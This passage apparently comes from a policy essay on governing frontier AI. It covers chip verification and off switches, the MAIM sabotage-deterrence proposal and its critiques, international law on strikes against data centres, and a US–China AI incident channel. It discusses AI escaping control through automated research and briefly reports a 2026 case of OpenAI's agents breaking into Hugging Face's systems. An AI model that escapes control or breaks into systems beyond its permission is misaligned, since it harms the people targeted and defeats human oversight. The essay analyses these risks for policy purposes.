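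Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also want chips to report their location. A server in a known place would send the chip a coded question and time the answer. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the answer arrives within two thousandths, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't make the answer arrive sooner. The method fails if the smuggler extracts the secret key that identifies the chip and puts it in another device near the server, so the chip must also resist tampering.

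A remote off switch could work through licences that expire. For example, each chip could need a new digital signature every week and shut down without one. A government that broke the agreement would lose the use of its chips within a week, without anyone entering its territory. Hendrycks and colleagues think that updates to firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, could add such functions to existing designs. Barnett and colleagues are much less optimistic, hence their low grades. I would plan on the lower grades until somebody demonstrates a lock that works against a government's engineers, who can take the chip apart.

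Neither the United States nor China would let the other switch off its data centres, so neither could issue the licences alone. They could share the authority. A very large training run would need both governments' approval to start, much as launching a nuclear missile requires two officers to act together, and either government could stop it. This power should cover only the largest training clusters, so that a trade dispute could not shut down data centres that hospitals rely on.

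Controlling chips becomes less useful as better training methods reduce the number needed to train a dangerous model. Barnett and colleagues therefore consider banning some research into these methods and tracking important researchers, which would intrude seriously on people who have done nothing wrong. They also describe a simpler plan to stop making advanced chips. Rival governments could easily check this because production is concentrated in a few dozen large, fragile factories. But the plan works best before the world has enough chips for a dangerous system, and in 2025 they cited a forecast that AI computing power would increase tenfold within two years.

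### Sanctions, sabotage and strikes

If a government refuses or breaks an agreement, other governments can start by making its project more expensive. They can cut its companies off from banks, refuse to sell it chips, or stop their own cloud providers from serving it. Sanctions helped persuade Iran to accept limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, though the United States abandoned that agreement three years later. Sanctions are weaker against a country that has a large economy and can withhold something in return, as China can with rare earth minerals. They can also take many years to work, which is longer than the two years the government in the example has.

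Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) expect governments to go further. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence, because the system would endanger it whether the rival kept control or lost it. Knowing this should discourage each side from trying to build one. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War. They describe a series of increasingly severe measures.

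1. Spies read the developers' messages and break into their devices.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the training data, the weights or the chips, so that the model turns out worse than expected.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centre's cooling or the power plants that supply it.
4. Armed forces attack the data centre or its power plants.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

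They think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. They want governments to keep the stalemate stable by explaining these steps to each other in advance, building large data centres far from cities, and developing better cyberattacks so that missiles aren't needed. They also want governments to agree not to fortify their data centres, just as the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972 so that each would remain vulnerable.

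In the Magma scenario, IAIA could urge governments to take drastic measures similar to those under MAIM, including cyberattacks and credible threats of military action. But IAIA would judge the danger as a trusted agency, whereas under MAIM each rival judges for itself. Even a trusted agency would have to be careful how it raised the alarm, because a frightened government might rush to deploy its own most powerful system first. Yudkowsky also wanted enforcement to follow from an agreement, and in 2023 he called for an international moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

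Attacks on nuclear programmes give some idea of what sabotage and strikes can achieve.

| Target | Attack | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1981 | Israeli air strike | Iraq pursued a secret enrichment programme |
| Suspected reactor, Syria, 2007 | Israeli air strike | No known retaliation or rebuilding |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran, about 2009–10 | Stuxnet worm | Iran replaced the damaged centrifuges and kept enriching uranium |
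| Nuclear sites, Iran, June 2025 | Israeli and American air strikes | Iran fired missiles at Israel and an American base, and suspended cooperation with inspectors |

The strike in Syria seems to have ended the project there, but the other attacks mainly caused delays. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. The 2025 strikes also made Iran's remaining nuclear work harder for outsiders to see.

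None of these countries could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. A closer parallel to stopping an American or Chinese AI project is the attack on China's nuclear programme that the Kennedy administration considered in the early 1960s. The administration asked whether the Soviet Union would help, but Moscow showed no interest. President Johnson decided against a strike, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

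A large data centre is easier to hit than an underground enrichment plant, but banks and hospitals may also depend on it. The project can continue after a strike if the owner has a copy of the model's weights elsewhere.

### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Deterrence persuades an opponent not to do something by making them expect to lose more than they would gain. MIRI's essay tests MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence. Most of them concern whether both sides know what progress is forbidden, whether a rival can detect that progress, whether a threatened attack would work, and whether the rival would dare to launch it.

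MIRI doubts that a foreign government could see enough of an AI project to know when to sabotage it. Developers can't reliably predict how capable their own next model will be. Even with full access to Astra, OpenAI was at first unsure whether the model had critical hacking capabilities, and a spy reading its staff's messages would have known less. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a government can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because the government needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

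Hendrycks and colleagues propose drawing the line at fully automated AI research, in which a large number of AI systems design their successors without people. They call this an intelligence recursion, and think it could produce superintelligence quickly and would probably escape control. MIRI objects that developers will approach this line in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. According to METR's figures, AI already helps Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, and it is hard to say how large a speedup should lead a rival to attack.

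*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that a vague line can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems to want to test how destructive it would have to be. This is a fair point, but vagueness is less dangerous in the case of cyberattacks. Everyone would notice a blackout caused by such an attack, whereas two governments could honestly disagree about whether an AI project had crossed the line.

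Hendrycks and Khoja add that early, mild attacks can show a rival what the attacker won't tolerate, and that deterrence works even if the victim never learns who attacked. I don't think both can be true of the same attack. A developer that mistakes sabotage for a software bug will fix the bug and carry on without learning that anyone objects to its project.

Sabotage might only delay a project, not stop it. Suppose training takes a year, and every two months a saboteur corrupts three weeks of work before anyone notices. If the developer goes back to an earlier copy each time, the project still finishes in a little over 18 months. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China likewise sabotage each other's projects regularly, and both keep advancing. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related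 targets in the other without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that data centres above ground can't currently be defended against hypersonic missiles, and that building them underground takes three to five times as long.

A six-month delay is enough if the attacker only wants to catch up with a rival three months ahead. It does little to reduce the danger of a misaligned system unless researchers use the time to make the system safer or governments use it to reach an agreement.

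The threat of losing only its AI project may not deter a government. Suppose it values getting superintelligence first at 100 and would lose 10, the cost of the project, if rivals wrecked it. If the rivals' probability of succeeding is s, the government's expected gain from going ahead is 100(1 − s) − 10s, which is positive until s reaches about 91%. If the rivals also threaten to do 90 units of damage to the rest of its economy, the break-even point falls to 50%. MIRI fears that this difference would push governments away from sabotage and towards much more dangerous threats.

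Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a related objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A government that stops voluntarily loses its programme, which is about what it would lose in an attack, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is still useful because the government has to spend money on protection instead of research, and may choose less risky methods to avoid provoking an attack. In the calculation, the prize is worth far less than 100 to a government that expects to lose control of its own system, so convincing evidence of misalignment might deter it more than new weapons would.

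A government also might not dare to carry out the threat. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he puts the chance that China would attack and delay American AI by at least six months at 60%, and the chance that the United States would then back down at 60% too. Together these give about a 25% chance of the whole sequence. The same figures imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down, which could start a war. Delaney's numbers are personal guesses, but anyone who recommends MAIM needs some estimate of how likely that outcome is.

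Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side searches the other's projects for signs of danger and is likely to misread them. He argues that nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence creates. They argue that frightened governments would consider sabotage anyway, and that it is safer if they have discussed it beforehand.

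Mazarr sees little sign so far that American or Chinese leaders expect a sudden, decisive defeat. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would justify a preventive war. He proposes that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each keeps up with the other and protects its society against misuse and accidents.

That protection would include hiding, dispersing and fortifying data centres. This would make a first strike less tempting but a halt much harder to verify, since inspectors rely on chips being in a few known places. MIRI prefers to draw the line much earlier, at the chip factories or large data centres that advanced AI requires. Satellites can detect a factory, and a government that loses one is years from superintelligence instead of weeks. However, such a line would also hold back harmless and useful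 AI.

### What international law allows

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states from using force against one another. "Force" has a narrow legal meaning here, which excludes sanctions and ordinary spying. Bombing a data centre clearly counts, and most lawyers think a cyberattack that causes similar physical damage does too. The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to the law on cyber operations, reports that its international experts agreed that the Stuxnet cyberattack was a use of force. The law is unsettled on sabotage that causes no physical damage, such as secretly corrupting a training run so that it produces a worse model.

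The same article forbids threats of force, so if bombing a data centre would be illegal, threatening to bomb it would be too. This is a problem for MAIM, which depends on each side knowing that the other is ready to attack.

The Security Council can authorise force against a threat to peace. It might do so against a small country, but the United States and China can each veto any resolution against themselves.

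Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also act against an attack that is about to happen. The traditional test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces from Canada destroyed in 1837. Under this test, the need for self-defence must be so immediate that it leaves no choice of means and no time for deliberation. A training run that will finish in six months doesn't meet this test, because there is still time to negotiate.

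Some governments, including the American and British ones, interpret "imminent" more loosely and consider whether they may have no later chance to prevent an attack. A government could argue that once its rival has superintelligence, it will be too late to resist. But it would still need evidence that the rival intends to attack, and building a powerful system doesn't prove that. After the Osirak strike, Israel claimed self-defence against a future nuclear attack, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

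Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war. A frightened rival may see it that way, but under the UN Charter, the right of self-defence depends on whether there is an armed attack. The law of self-defence applies even less clearly to an honest developer with a misaligned system, because the developer does not intend to attack anyone.

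Countermeasures are a milder remedy than force. If one state breaks international law, another may break one of its own obligations to that state to make it stop, for example by suspending a trade agreement or perhaps disabling a server. The response must be proportionate and can't involve force. Finding an earlier breach is difficult because no treaty generally forbids a country to build very powerful AI.

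Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a duty to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They base this duty on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious and irreversible harm. If courts accepted this argument, a government that let its companies take such risks might be breaching its duty, and other states could respond with countermeasures. But lawyers still disagree about what the precautionary principle requires. A conditional treaty like the one Scholefield and colleagues propose would be much clearer, because a country that refused to stop a model that had failed its examination would be breaking a written promise.

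The last possible justification is necessity, which sometimes allows a state to break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger and doesn't seriously harm another state's essential interest. The International Court of Justice considered this justification in 1997, after Hungary had abandoned a joint dam project, partly out of fear for its drinking water. The court said that even a distant danger can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable, but found Hungary's fears too uncertain.

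Necessity is a more favourable argument than self-defence for someone worried about misaligned AI, because it doesn't require an attacker. But nobody can yet show that an unfinished system is certain to cause a catastrophe. Necessity also can't excuse aggression, so it wouldn't justify a bombing campaign. And a state can't plead necessity if it helped to create the danger, so a government that had been racing to build the same thing would have trouble making the argument.

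### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

Governments that can't agree on limits may still agree to warn each other. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents both governments' statements. Both governments promise another exchange, by November according to the United States and in November according to China. The American statement also uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese statement uses "AI".

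Neither government accepted any limit on its own systems. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same. President Xi said AI must always remain under human control. The Greek site InfoCom reported that the White House gave no date for opening the channel and didn't say which incidents it would cover or what each side would share.

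Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested which incidents the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely one was an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons.

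If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company in July 2026 instead of Hugging Face, the Chinese government might have suspected an American cyberattack and prepared to retaliate, so a warning would have been valuable. But a government can only use the channel to share what it knows, and OpenAI took about nine days to recognise its own agents. Triolo therefore thinks both countries must first require their companies to report serious incidents. California's usual 15-day deadline would be much too slow for this.

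Each government would also have to believe the other's warning. An attacker could call a deliberate attack an accident, and a government may hesitate to report a real accident because the details would reveal what its systems can do. Technical staff who already know each other could resolve some of these doubts by comparing server names and stolen passwords, as OpenAI and Hugging Face eventually did.

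Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the summit's limited results may be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits that would preserve the American lead. He still thought talks could help both governments understand the dangers. The technical staff involved in those talks could later help inspect data centres, if the two governments ever agree to a halt.
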